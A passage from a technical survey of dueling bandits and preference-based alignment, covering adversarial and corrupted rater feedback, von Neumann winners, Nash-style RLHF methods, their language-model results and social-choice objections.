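and that no learner can improve on the order K/Δ² when T is large. Dropping weak options early wouldn't help, because the learner needs random opponents to measure Borda scores. With ten options, a lead of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.3 million for a million rounds, which is useless. For a billion rounds it is 1.7 million, a tenth of the limit for Dueling-EXP3. But a learner that commits to one option for good is exposed if the lead later reverses. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) addresses this with a single algorithm for both cases. It starts as if preferences were stable, keeps monitoring after it has settled on an option, and switches to an adversarial method if the data look wrong.

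The benchmark can be too easy. Suppose A has a Borda score of 0.8 in the first half of the rounds and 0.2 in the second, B has the reverse, and C has 0.5 throughout. All three have the same total, so a learner that always shows C has no regret, although showing A and then B would have scored 0.3 more per round. Some researchers therefore compare the learner with the best option in each round. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) improves on an earlier guarantee of this kind, which required the learner to know how much the preferences would change.

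Showing more options at once doesn't improve the regret rate. In Gajane's version, the learner shows m options and sees which one the rater likes best. The algorithm fills the m places with copies of two options, and its regret is at most 8.13(K log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3). A matching lower bound shows that no other way of choosing the options can improve on this by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. The analysis does assume that a rater chooses among several options according to a formula based on the pairwise probabilities.

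In all these versions, the adversary fixes the preferences in advance, so the guarantees don't cover raters whose tastes shift in response to what the learner shows them.

### When the pair shown affects what comes next

What a recommendation system shows its user changes what the user does next. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) extends the adversarial setting to sequences of decisions. Each of T episodes has H steps, and at each step the learner is in one of S states, such as a user's current context. It shows the user two of K options and sees which one the user prefers. The pair shown may affect the next state. The preferences can change arbitrarily between episodes, and the learner competes with the best fixed rule for choosing pairs in each state.

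The learner can't draw the two options independently, as Dueling-EXP3 does. A rule that shows option 1 against itself half the time and option 2 against itself otherwise never shows 1 against 2. Independent draws would show that pair half the time, and the user could end up in different states. Instead, the learner reserves a small share of its visits to each state for completely random pairs and estimates all K Borda scores from those visits alone. Its regret is of order

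$$(H^3 S K)^{1/3}\, T^{2/3}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that no learner can do better. If the pairs didn't affect the next state, H³ would become H². The difference is a factor of H^(1/3), or about 2 for ten steps. It arises because the informative comparisons can also lead the user into bad states for the rest of the episode, so each one costs of order H instead of a constant.

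With ten steps, 100 states, ten options and a million episodes, the formula gives a regret of about a million over ten million steps. This assumes that the learner knows how pairs lead to states. If it has to learn this, the guarantee gains terms that Tsuchiya and colleagues call lower-order because they grow more slowly with T. One of them, HS⁴K², is 100 billion in this example, so the guarantee would be uninformative until about ten billion episodes. A second algorithm avoids solving a large optimization problem in every episode, but its guarantee is weaker by a factor of H^(1/3)K^(2/3), which is about 10 here. All the results are specific to Borda scores. The researchers used AI models to tighten both the main guarantee and the lower bound while revising the paper.

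### The ranking that contradicts the fewest answers

A developer may want a full ranking that agrees with as many individual verdicts as possible, which is a different goal from ranking by average record. In the previous section's example, the order X, Y, Z goes against fewer majorities than the Borda order X, Z, Y.

Ailon (2010), in *An Active Learning Algorithm for Ranking from Pairwise Preferences*, gives a guarantee for this goal. Each pair has one fixed answer, the answers may be wrong or circular in any pattern, and each answer the learner looks up counts as one comparison. The learner's ranking contradicts at most (1 + ε) times as many answers as the best possible ranking. If the best ranking contradicts 1,000 answers and ε is 0.1, the learner's contradicts at most 1,100. The learner needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ K log⁵ K comparisons, while looking up every pair takes K(K − 1)/2.

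Asking about random pairs doesn't work well when the best ranking contradicts few answers, because the learner then mostly needs to settle the order of near neighbours, and only 0.2% of the pairs among 1,000 options are neighbours. Ailon's learner starts with a rough ranking from QuickSort, a standard sorting method that picks a random option, splits the others into those that beat it and those that lose to it, and repeats this within each part. The learner improves the ranking by moving single options when sampled answers suggest that a move would remove many contradictions. It then cuts the list in two and works on each part separately. It stops cutting a block when the block is tiny or so full of contradictions that no order fits it well. In a block full of contradictions, a random sample of pairs is enough, because even the best order contradicts many answers and a small relative error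 is easy to achieve.

*Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* (Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra, 2011) reduces the number of comparisons to order ε⁻³ K log⁴ K, with a failure probability of at most 1/K². The learner samples opponents for each option at many distances in the current ranking, so nearby options are sampled more often than they would be under uniform sampling.

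Even so, with ε = 0.1, natural logarithms and no hidden constant, the formula gives fewer comparisons than comparing every pair only above roughly 300 million options. QuickSort alone, the first step of the older method, is more practical. It needs on the order of K log K comparisons, very roughly 100,000 for 10,000 options, instead of the 50 million needed to compare every pair. On average, its ranking contradicts at most three times as many answers as the best ranking does.

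Even when the learner has every answer, finding the best ranking is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases in reasonable time. The guarantee limits the number of answers the learner requests but not the computation time. It also measures success by agreement with the raters' answers, so a bias that most raters share stays in the ranking.

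## Finding a mixture of answers that nothing beats

Counting wins always produces a best response, but when preferences are circular, some other response beats it. In the first section's example, X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% and Z beats X 60%, so each response loses to another. A developer who wants no alternative to win more than half the time can draw the response at random, in suitable fixed proportions.

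### Why an unbeaten mixture always exists

For X, Y and Z, the right proportions are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Each cell below is a response's share of the mixture times its chance of beating the opponent, and the last column is the sum of the row.

| Opponent | From X (share 1/6) | From Y (share 1/6) | From Z (share 2/3) | Mixture wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.3% | 1.7% | 40.0% | 50% |
| Y | 15.0% | 8.3% | 26.7% | 50% |
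| Z | 6.7% | 10.0% | 33.3% | 50% |

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) defines a von Neumann winner as a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against every single option. It also wins at least half the time against every other mixture, because the win rate against a mixture is the average of the win rates against its options.

The proof that such a mixture always exists treats the choice as a game. Two players each pick an option, a rater compares the two, and the player whose option the rater prefers wins. Let v be the highest win rate a player can guarantee when announcing a mixture first. If both play well, the first player wins v of the time and the second wins 1 − v. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that announcing first is no disadvantage when players can randomise. The rules are the same for both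 players, so v equals 1 − v and both are one half, which means that no option beats the first player's mixture more than half the time. The proof doesn't assume scores, a link function or transitivity, only that the chances of i beating j and of j beating i add up to 100%. If raters favour one position, a developer should therefore vary which answer appears first.

In a cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. X beats Y 90% of the time, 40 points above an even split, and the other two margins are 10 points, so Z gets four times the share of X or Y. If X beat Y only 60% of the time, all three shares would be 1/3. The bigger win over Y therefore halves X's share, because it makes X a stronger opponent and Z is the response that beats X.

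Against a response drawn uniformly at random from the three, the Borda choice, X, wins 60% of the time and the mixture wins 50%. The mixture does better in the worst case, because X wins only 40% of the time against Z, while no response beats the mixture more than half the time.

Adding identical copies of an option also leaves its total share of the mixture unchanged, whereas it can change the Borda winner, as Dudík and colleagues point out. Suppose a language model produces the same answer Z five times, so the pool contains X, Y and five copies of Z. Y now has the highest Borda score, 0.52 against 0.48 for X, because Y beats every copy. The von Neumann winner still gives X and Y 1/6 each and splits the remaining 2/3 among the copies.

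If a Condorcet winner exists, the mixture consists of that option alone. In the previous section's example, where 60% of raters rank three answers A-B-C and 40% rank them B-C-A, the von Neumann winner is A alone, while the Borda winner is B.

### Learning the mixture from comparisons

Dudík and colleagues study learners that see some context before they choose, such as a user's search query. They treat each policy, a rule that picks an option for each context, as an option and look for a mixture of policies that no policy beats. They define regret with the formula from the first section, but replace the best option with the policy that would have done best against the options shown, which removes the negative regret seen there. For example, a learner that always shows Z does well against X but has a regret of 0.2 per round against Y.

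Their algorithm with the lowest regret, SparringEXP4.P, runs two copies of a bandit algorithm against each other, one picking the left option and the other the right. If the rater prefers the left option, the left copy gains a point and the right copy loses one, and both adjust the weights of their policies. The regret grows like √T, even if an adversary sets the preferences in every round, which is better than the T^(2/3) that Borda regret requires. In the previous section's hard case, a learner had to compare good options with bad ones to find the special one. That isn't necessary here, because the good options tie with one another and beat all the bad ones, so nothing beats any of them.

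The algorithm takes a lot of computing time and memory because it keeps a weight for every policy, and a hundred yes-or-no settings describe 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰. Two other algorithms, SparringFPL and ProjectedGD, do not keep these weights. They show random pairs for a while, then compute a mixture from the recorded comparisons and use it for the remaining rounds. To compute the mixture, they use a classification routine that takes the recorded contexts with a loss for each option and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. The table gives the orders of growth for N policies and a failure probability δ. The figures are for ten options, a million rounds, N = 2¹⁰⁰ and δ = 0.05, and leave out constants.

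| Algorithm | Order of regret | Regret in the example | Computing cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparringEXP4.P | √(KT ln(N/δ)) | 27,000 | About 10³⁰ weights |
| SparringFPL | (KT)^(2/3) (ln(N/δ))^(1/3) | 193,000 | About 50 billion calls to the routine |
| ProjectedGD | (KT)^(2/3) (ln(N/δ))^(1/3) | 193,000 | About 70 billion calls to the routine |

The last two are efficient only in that the computation they need doesn't grow in proportion to the number of policies. Each call amounts to training a classifier, so a developer could not run them at this size. They also assume that contexts and preferences come from one fixed distribution.

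### Turning preferences into a game over several steps

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, study learning from arbitrary preferences in tasks that involve a sequence of decisions. They reduce it to finding an equilibrium of a two-player game, which researchers had already studied. Each player acts in a separate copy of the task, and the copies are linked only by the payoff, which is the chance that a rater prefers one player's run to the other's. At an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy, each player's policy is a von Neumann winner of the original task.

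If raters judge only how a run ends, each player can use an existing algorithm for rewards that an adversary chooses. The player whose run the rater prefers gets a reward of 1 at the last step, and the other gets 0. With S states, K options per step and H steps, the method needs on the order of H³S²K/ε² runs, each with a comparison, to reach a duality gap of ε. The duality gap, the usual measure of how far a policy is from unbeaten, is the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the policy minus the policy's own lowest win rate. A gap of 0.1 means that no opponent beats the policy more than 55% of the time.

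If raters follow a known link function, order H³SK/ε² runs are enough. Dropping that assumption multiplies the number of runs by S, so a problem with 100 states needs 100 times as many. The number of comparisons need not rise, because the reward-based method needs order H²S²K²/(α²ε²) of them, where α is the smallest slope of the link function. The two results are only roughly comparable, since ε measures lost reward when the link function is known and the duality gap when none is assumed.

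With infinitely many states, the number of runs needed becomes extremely large. If the task is linear in d features, Wang and colleagues' guarantee requires on the order of d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ runs, and the H¹⁴ factor alone is 10¹⁴ for a task with ten steps. They also prove that when the link function is unknown, it can be impossible to tell which policy has the highest reward, even with only two candidates for the function. A von Neumann winner doesn't depend on the link function, but it may not be the policy with the highest reward if chance affects the outcomes.

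### Self-play

Training two language models against each other is expensive and often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one is enough. If two players start with the same mixture and follow the same rule, they stay identical throughout, so a single learner can play against itself. Let q(i) be the probability that the current policy gives answer i. A typical update is

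$$q_{t+1}(i) \propto q_t(i)\, e^{\eta\, w_t(i)}, \qquad w_t(i) = \sum_j q_t(j)\, p(i,j)$$

where w(i) is the answer's win rate against the current policy and η is the step size. In practice, the learner samples several answers, has a person or a model compare them, and uses each answer's share of wins as its reward.

If X, Y and Z start with equal shares, X wins 60% of the time against the current policy, Z 50% and Y 40%. With η = 1, one update changes the shares to 37% for X, 33% for Z and 30% for Y. X gains first, although it should end up with only a sixth of the mixture. As X's share grows, Z's win rate rises and Z takes over, and then Y starts to win. The policy keeps moving around the cycle, and the guarantee covers only the average of all T versions of the policy. Swamy and colleagues showed this with a simulated four-legged robot and circular preferences over the direction it walked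 in. Its final positions traced out a full circle during training.

To use the average, a developer would have to keep every version and pick one at random for each answer, which is impractical for large models. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proposes Nash-MD, an algorithm in which the final version of the policy converges. It modifies the game by penalising both players for moving away from the starting model, and trains the current policy against a blend of itself and that model. With penalty strength τ, the KL divergence between the equilibrium of this modified game and the final version is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T updates. If τ is 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 updates.

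The penalty also moves the equilibrium. For X, Y and Z with equal starting shares and τ = 0.1, the new shares are about 39%, 13% and 48%, quite far from the 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 without the penalty, but no response beats the new mixture more than about 53% of the time. The proof in *Nash Learning* covers only policies that can set each answer's probability separately, which a neural network can't do. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that the final version of the policy converges in a similar penalised game, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends such a result to policies with adjustable parameters. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) gives another convergence result, in which the speed of convergence depends on the structure of the preferences.

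Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the average converge faster in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* by using the previous round's win rates as a forecast of the next round's. The learner updates once on the forecast and again after seeing the actual result. Because the policy changes slowly, the forecast is usually close. This reduces the duality gap from at most 4√D/√T to at most 4√D/T, where D measures how far any policy can be from the starting one. With ten answers and equal starting shares, √D is about 1.5. After 100 updates, an opponent could win up to 80% of the time under the old bound and 53% under the new one. The proof again concerns the average, but Zhang and colleagues' implementation outputs the final policy.

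### Learning the preferences first

Self-play needs far more comparisons than people can supply, so developers usually train a preference model to stand in for raters. It reads two answers together and estimates the chance that a rater would pick the first. *Nash Learning* argues that such a model depends less on the choice of questions than Bradley–Terry scores do, since it can learn each pair's probability separately. For X, Y and Z, asking about one pair less often would make that pair's estimate noisier but would not change the ranking in the long run. But if raters never compared X with Y, the model's estimate for that pair would be a guess.

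Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model from the same Llama 3 model and data. On reasoning questions in a public test, the preference model picked the right answer 94.8% of the time and the reward model 87.8%. On chat and safety questions, their accuracies were within two percentage points. The gap on reasoning questions may arise because reading two solutions side by side makes an error easier to spot, so it doesn't show that raters' preferences are circular.

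They also explain why a fixed set of comparisons is unlikely to be enough. Their guarantee for that case depends on how well the data cover the answers that the final policy and its rivals would give. In one earlier RLHF run that they cite, the trained model was on average more than e²⁵ (72 billion) times as likely as the starting model to give its answers, so data from the starting model would almost never contain them. Their method therefore collects new comparisons during training. One policy plays the equilibrium of the current preference model, while a second looks for answers where that model's predictions are most uncertain. In the experiments, the second policy gave the best of four samples.

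A developer can also skip the training and compute the mixture when a user asks a question. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw a number of answers from an existing model, ask a preference model about every pair, and solve for the unbeaten mixture. Their guarantee limits the duality gap to

$$3\,\varepsilon\, C_{\text{uni}}$$

where ε is the preference model's typical error and C_uni measures how poorly the original model covers the possible answers. For ten equally likely answers, C_uni is 10. An error of two percentage points then gives a bound of 0.6, so some answer might still win 80% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

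C_uni equals one divided by the probability of the least likely answer. A language model gives most long answers a tiny probability, so the bound is too loose to be useful over the full range of answers it could write. With scalar rewards, the corresponding loss grows only with the square root of the best policy's coverage. Dropping the reward model therefore adds more loss when the original model rarely produces good answers.

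### Results with language models

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently reimplemented Direct Nash Optimization, a method that approximates self-play. In each of three rounds, the model writes several answers, a stronger model scores them along with an answer of its own, and the first model trains on pairs of answers whose scores clearly differ. The table lists the results of this and other work. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model.

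| Method | Compared with | Result | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, best of six settings | Standard RLHF | Preferred 59.8% of the time | PaLM 2 |
| Plain self-play, same experiment | Standard RLHF | Preferred 48.9% of the time | PaLM 2 |
| Ye and colleagues, new comparisons | Training on fixed comparisons | Preferred 78% of the time | The preference model that labelled the training data |
| Ye and colleagues, new comparisons | Training on fixed comparisons | 17.7% against 9.4% on AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 |
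| Zhang and colleagues, two starting models | Strongest rival method | AlpacaEval 2.0 scores higher by a fifth and a tenth | The benchmark's AI judge |
| Tsai and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Same model before training | 45.3% against 31.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4o |
| Hosseini and colleagues, mixture of 64 samples | Same model without the mixture | 73.5% against 62.9% on summaries | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

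All these results come from AI judges, so they don't show that people prefer the answers. *Nash Learning* tested twelve versions of its approach, and only five beat standard RLHF, one of them by 0.1 points. The paper says the comparison isn't meant to show that either method is better, partly because the two used different models of raters' preferences. Ye and colleagues' gain may come from collecting new comparisons rather than dropping the Bradley–Terry model.

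Tsai and colleagues' results are the hardest to credit to the theory. The stronger model gives each answer a single score, and single scores can't represent circular preferences, so the experiment doesn't test whether handling cycles helps. GPT-4o was both the models' teacher and their judge, and Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that judges favour models trained on their own output. Removing the teacher's answers from training lowered the models' results by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues say the theoretical procedure's guarantees don't apply to the practical one. They also note that a similar model reached 44.7% on the public version of the benchmark when trained with a method that assumes each answer has a fixed score.

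Swamy and colleagues tested circular preferences directly, though not with language models. With three options and several mixes of raters, self-play found the unbeaten mixture almost exactly, while using a reward model usually led to a single option. When they flipped some raters' answers at random in simulated robot tasks, self-play did as well as a reward model on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out some of the noise because it learns from many comparisons at once.

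### When the majority is wrong or changes

The guarantee is about which responses raters pick, so an error they share counts as a preference. In the second section's example, plain formatting lowers a response's share of raters' picks from 52% to 47%, so if the response had only one rival, the von Neumann winner would never include it. A preference model can also add its own errors, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method may inherit the model's biases, especially on prompts unlike those in its training data.

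The guarantees for language models also hold only if preferences stay fixed. Suppose the developer computes the mixture for X, Y and Z, and then tastes change so that X beats Y only 40% of the time. Y now beats both X and Z, and it beats the old mixture 58% of the time. SparringEXP4.P allows for such changes, but it is only guaranteed to do about as well as the best single policy over the whole period.

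### Objections from the theory of voting

Researchers in social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, knew the von Neumann winner as a maximal lottery long before machine learning researchers adopted it. According to Wang and colleagues, it is the only rule that satisfies two consistency requirements. The first is that pooling two groups of raters who arrive at the same mixture must leave that mixture unchanged, which matters when developers combine data sets. The second is a stronger form of immunity to copies.

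*Nash Learning* argues that a mixture also reflects the diversity of raters better than a single answer does. In its example, three types of rater, each about a third of the population, produce a cycle among three answers. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a language model trained with a reward model gives only one answer, and if that type is slightly more common, it gives only another answer. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time.

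That argument depends on the cycle. With two answers and a 60–40 split, the von Neumann winner always shows the majority's choice, so the other 40% never get the answer they prefer. A small shift in opinion across 50% switches it completely. The penalty in Nash-MD softens this, so with τ = 0.1 and equal starting shares, it would show the majority's choice 73% of the time.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that ordinary reward modelling can't rank a Condorcet winner below another answer when each pair has a single label, which is common in practice. Every recorded preference is then 0% or 100%, and the fitted scores rank answers by the number of rivals they beat. They recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before training when several raters judge it. In the A-B-C example, that would put A first instead of B.

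The defence of single labels applies to the recorded answers, which may not match the population's preferences. If a different random rater judges each of the three pairs in that example, A beats both rivals only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), B beats both 40% of the time, and the remaining 24% of cases are cycles. Majority voting also discards the margins, so X, Y and Z would all get equal scores.

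Xiao and colleagues also question whether training should aim for a single winning answer, since a language model produces a distribution of answers. They propose that the model's odds of giving one answer rather than another should match raters' odds of preferring it, where possible. If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the model would give the majority's choice 60% of the time. They find that RLHF can meet this goal but fails a further requirement of fairness between groups of raters when preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model.

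## Limiting the total error instead of describing it

A learner that looks for a von Neumann winner can't correct a mistake that most raters share, because it has no standard for judging their answers. A corruption budget provides one without a formula for the errors. The learner assumes that an ideal rater exists and that the real answers differ from the ideal rater's by at most C in total over T rounds. Within that limit, the errors can follow any pattern. For example, they may all occur on one afternoon, all favour the same option, or come from someone trying to mislead the learner.

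*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) introduced such a limit for ordinary bandits, motivated by click fraud, fake reviews and email spam. Its algorithm was meant to work well when most of the data are honest and to get worse gradually as the dishonest share grows. Di, He and Gu recount in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) that the regret of this early algorithm was about C times what it would be without errors, whereas the best later algorithms only add an amount proportional to C. If the regret without errors is 1,000 and C is 100, multiplying by C gives 100,000 and adding C gives 1,100.

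### Flipped answers and shifted values

Researchers measure the total error, C, in different ways, so values of C from different papers can't be compared directly. In Di and colleagues' setup, an adversary sees the two options and the ideal rater's pick in each round, and either passes the pick on or reverses it. C is the number of reversals.

Cheng and colleagues have honest people in mind, who misjudge what the options are worth to them. The error shifts the gap in value before the rater picks:

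$$\hat p_t(i,j) = \sigma\big(r(i) - r(j) + c_t(i,j)\big)$$

Here r(i) is the value of option i to the ideal rater, σ is the link function and c_t(i, j) is the error in round t. C is the sum of the sizes of these errors. The error can depend on the pair shown and on everything that happened in earlier rounds.

Shifting the gap between two options does less damage than flipping answers. Under the logistic curve, an option that leads by 3 wins 95% of the time. Shifting the gap by 1 against it lowers that to 88%, but an adversary who can flip answers can make it lose every time.

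*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the changes in the preference probability itself. Suppose in 1,000 comparisons plain formatting lowers a response's chance of winning from 50% to 45%. The table shows how large C is under each measure.

| What C adds up | C in the example |
|---|---|
| Flipped answers | About 50, if the adversary reverses one win in ten |
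| Shifts in the gap between values | About 200, since a shift of 0.2 turns 50% into 45% |
| Changes in the preference probability | 50 |

Even with a limit on the total error, the learner still needs assumptions about the ideal rater. Di and colleagues and Shi and colleagues assume that this rater follows a link function the learner knows. Cheng and colleagues assume a smooth link function and values that fall steadily away from a single best option. The results for a finite set of options assume the least, requiring only fixed preference probabilities and a Condorcet winner.

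### What the errors cost with a finite set of options

*Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil, 2021) gives an algorithm for K options that doesn't need the value of C. In this setting, the adversary decides which answers to reverse before the learner chooses a pair. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* gives a simpler algorithm for the same setting, which doesn't need C either. The simpler algorithm runs one copy of a bandit algorithm for each side of the pair, like SparringEXP4.P in the previous section.

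The errors only add to the algorithm's regret. The regret computed from the altered answers is at most of order √(KT), whatever preferences the adversary sets. Altering the answers by a total of C changes the regret by at most an amount proportional to C, so the regret measured by the ideal rater's preferences is at most of order √(KT) + C. If the Condorcet winner beats every rival by a clear margin, the √(KT) term becomes logarithmic in T.

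The next table includes an algorithm by Di and colleagues for options with d numerical features, whose weighted sum is the option's value. The orders leave out constants and all logarithms except log T. Δ is the Condorcet winner's lead, assumed to be the same over every rival, and κ is the smallest slope of the link function.

| Result | Order of regret | Needs C in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, K options | K²C/Δ + K³/Δ² + (K log T)/Δ | No |
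| *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, K options | C + (K log T)/Δ | No |
| Di and colleagues, d features | (d√T + dC)/κ | Yes |

With ten options, a lead of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the bound of Agarwal and colleagues is about 1.1 million. This is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 per round, or 1 million in total. The bound in *Versatile Dueling Bandits* is about 2,400, but it covers only the average regret, while the older bound holds with high probability.

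C is also larger here than the number of wrong answers the learner receives, because it includes every reversed duel between the best option and a rival, whether or not the learner shows that pair. An adversary who reverses all nine of the best option's duels in one round adds nine to C, although the learner sees at most one of them.

### Trusting unfamiliar comparisons less

With features, one wrong answer can mislead the learner about many options at once. The harm depends on how much the learner already knows. If it has seen only four comparisons of a certain kind, one flipped answer moves the observed win rate by 25 percentage points. After 400 comparisons, it moves the rate by a quarter of a point. The algorithm of Di and colleagues therefore gives less weight to answers about unfamiliar comparisons. In each round:

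1. The learner fits the feature weights to all past answers by weighted maximum likelihood.
2. It shows the pair with the highest sum of estimated values plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two options.
3. The rater answers, and the adversary may flip the answer.
4. The learner gives the answer the weight min(1, α/u), where u is its uncertainty about that difference and α is about √d/C, leaving out the effect of the link function.

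With four features and C = 100, α is 0.02. An answer about a pair with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.04, and one with an uncertainty of 0.01 gets full weight. No single answer can then push the estimate by more than about α, so C flipped answers together push it by at most about √d, which is the size of the error that ordinary noise causes. The learner also discounts honest answers about unfamiliar pairs, so it learns about those pairs more slowly, which produces the dC term in the bound.

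The learner uses C to set α, so it needs to know C in advance or guess an upper limit on it. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the order (d√T + dC)/κ for every link function. Ignoring constants, flipped answers add little to this bound until C passes √T. With a million answers, that is 1,000 flips, or 0.1%.

For the logistic curve, the factor 1/κ is about 9.5 if the values of two options never differ by more than 2, and about 405 if they can differ by 6. A second algorithm, for the logistic curve only, removes κ from the part of the regret that grows with √T, but not from the part that grows with C. The adversary can wait for a pair whose values are far apart, where the curve is almost flat. An option that leads by 6 should lose only about once in 400 comparisons, so a false loss is strong evidence against it.

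### Why no learner can avoid the cost of C

Suppose there are two options, and the ideal rater is either Ann, who values option 1 at 0.1 more than option 2, or Ben, who values option 2 at 0.1 more than option 1. With a linear link function, p = (1 + gap)/2, each of them picks their favourite 55% of the time. If an error shifts the gap by 0.1 against the favourite in every comparison, the gap becomes zero and both people pick each option half the time. The learner then can't tell Ann from Ben, however many questions it asks.

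If the learner shows option 1 against itself, it has no regret with Ann and a regret of 0.1 per round with Ben. If it shows the two options together, its regret is 0.05 per round with either person. Whatever the learner does, its regret averages 0.05 per round across the two people, so its total over 10,000 rounds is at least 500 with at least one of them. The shifts add up to at most 1,000, so the errors have caused regret of at least half of C.

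Cheng and colleagues prove that this cost remains even if errors shrink over time. They cite behavioural studies in which people refine their preferences as they gain experience, and they assume that the error in round t is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. The total error is then of order T^ρ. One might expect such raters to be much easier to learn from than an adversary who can save up errors for the worst moment. But Cheng and colleagues show that every learner has regret of at least order

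$$d \cdot \max\big(\sqrt{T},\; T^{\rho}\big)$$

on some problem, where d is the dimension of the options. Since T^ρ is the order of C, this is d times the larger of √T and C. The result holds even if the learner knows ρ, and so knows how fast the errors shrink.

The example of Ann and Ben shows why the shrinking doesn't help. With ρ = 0.75 and a constant of 1, the largest error allowed is 1 in the first round, 0.32 in round 100 and 0.1 in round 10,000. A shift of 0.1 is within the limit in all of these rounds, so it can hide the difference between Ann and Ben throughout. The larger limits in the early rounds aren't needed, since hiding the difference uses at most 1,000 of the roughly 1,330 that the limits add up to over the 10,000 rounds. Over a million rounds, the shift would have to be about 0.03. Each mistake would then add less regret, but the learner would make mistakes for 100 times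 as long, so the total regret would be about 32 times as large.

The proof by Cheng and colleagues follows the same idea with a continuous range of options. An option is a point a with d coordinates, and its value is

$$\theta_1 a_1 + \dots + \theta_d a_d - \tfrac12 |a|^2$$

where each θ is either β or −β. The two possible raters differ in the sign of one coordinate, θ_i. An error of −βa_i for the rater with the positive sign and +βa_i for the other cancels that coordinate, so their reports are identical. The learner has to guess the sign, and a wrong guess costs more when β is large. A large β also needs larger errors to hide it. The proof picks a β² of the same order as the error allowed in the last round, T^(ρ−1), so a loss of that size in each of T rounds adds up to order T^ρ. Repeating the argument for each coordinate gives the factor d.

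This part of the proof assumes the learner sees noisy values directly, which is an easier problem than learning from comparisons. A linear link function then extends the result to comparisons. The number of coordinates can be at most about T^(1−ρ), which is 10 in the example above. The √T part of the bound comes from ordinary noise and applies when ρ is below one half, so a total error smaller than √T doesn't change the order of the regret.

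The same lower bound holds when values are weighted sums of features, which settles a question left open by earlier work on users who are still learning their own tastes. Cheng and colleagues designed an algorithm for the shrinking errors, RoSMID, that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors when given ρ. They say their result only "hints" that shrinking errors are as hard to handle as arbitrary ones. For the continuous options they study, nobody had shown how much worse arbitrary errors could be.

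### More raters reduce noise but not shared errors

Shi and colleagues study what a developer gains by asking M raters about every pair. Their learner acts over several steps, as in a game or a driving task. In each round it produces one run, and a fixed reference policy produces another. Each of the M raters says which run is better. Regret measures how far the learner's chance of beating the reference, in the ideal rater's eyes, falls short of the best possible chance. Each rater may depart from the ideal preference probabilities by at most C in total, and given the two runs, the raters answer independently. If the learner already knows how its actions affect the task, its regret is of order

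$$\sqrt{T/M} + C$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the number of features.

The √(T/M) part comes from noise. Averaging M answers divides the variance by M, so four raters halve the noise, but averaging doesn't reduce C. Regret can't grow more slowly than the two parts combined, apart from the same kinds of factors, and Shi and colleagues prove this separately for each part. For the noise, they use a set of options in which only one is better than the reference, by a margin too small for MT answers to reveal. For C, they use two possible raters like Ann and Ben, whose answers are always an even split.

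The table gives the results for 10,000 rounds, without constants or the factor for features. The last row is for a learner that pools all the answers as if they came from the ideal rater. Shi and colleagues show that this learner's regret can be of order C√T, up to the maximum of T.

| Raters | C = 0 | C = 50 | C = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 600 |
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 550 |
| 16 | 25 | 75 | 525 |
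| 100 | 10 | 60 | 510 |
| Naive pooling, worst case | no extra cost | 5,000 | 10,000 |

With four raters, the noise term is √(10,000/4) = 50. Once C passes about 50, the errors contribute more than the noise, and extra raters help little. At C = 500, going from 4 raters to 100 multiplies the labelling cost by 25 and lowers the sum of the two from 550 to 510.

Naive pooling does far worse because the learner's margins of error allow only for noise. If the raters share an error, the true preferences can lie outside those margins. The learner favours options that might still turn out to be good, so it can keep choosing poor ones for many rounds. Adding raters narrows the margins without moving them closer to the true preferences. Shi and colleagues' method avoids this problem by weighting answers much as Di and colleagues do.

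The 5,000 is a worst case, and real errors may do much less harm. The proof shows that the rater problem contains a linear bandit with altered rewards, and takes the C√T term from earlier research on such bandits. It doesn't estimate how often pools of human raters make errors of that kind.

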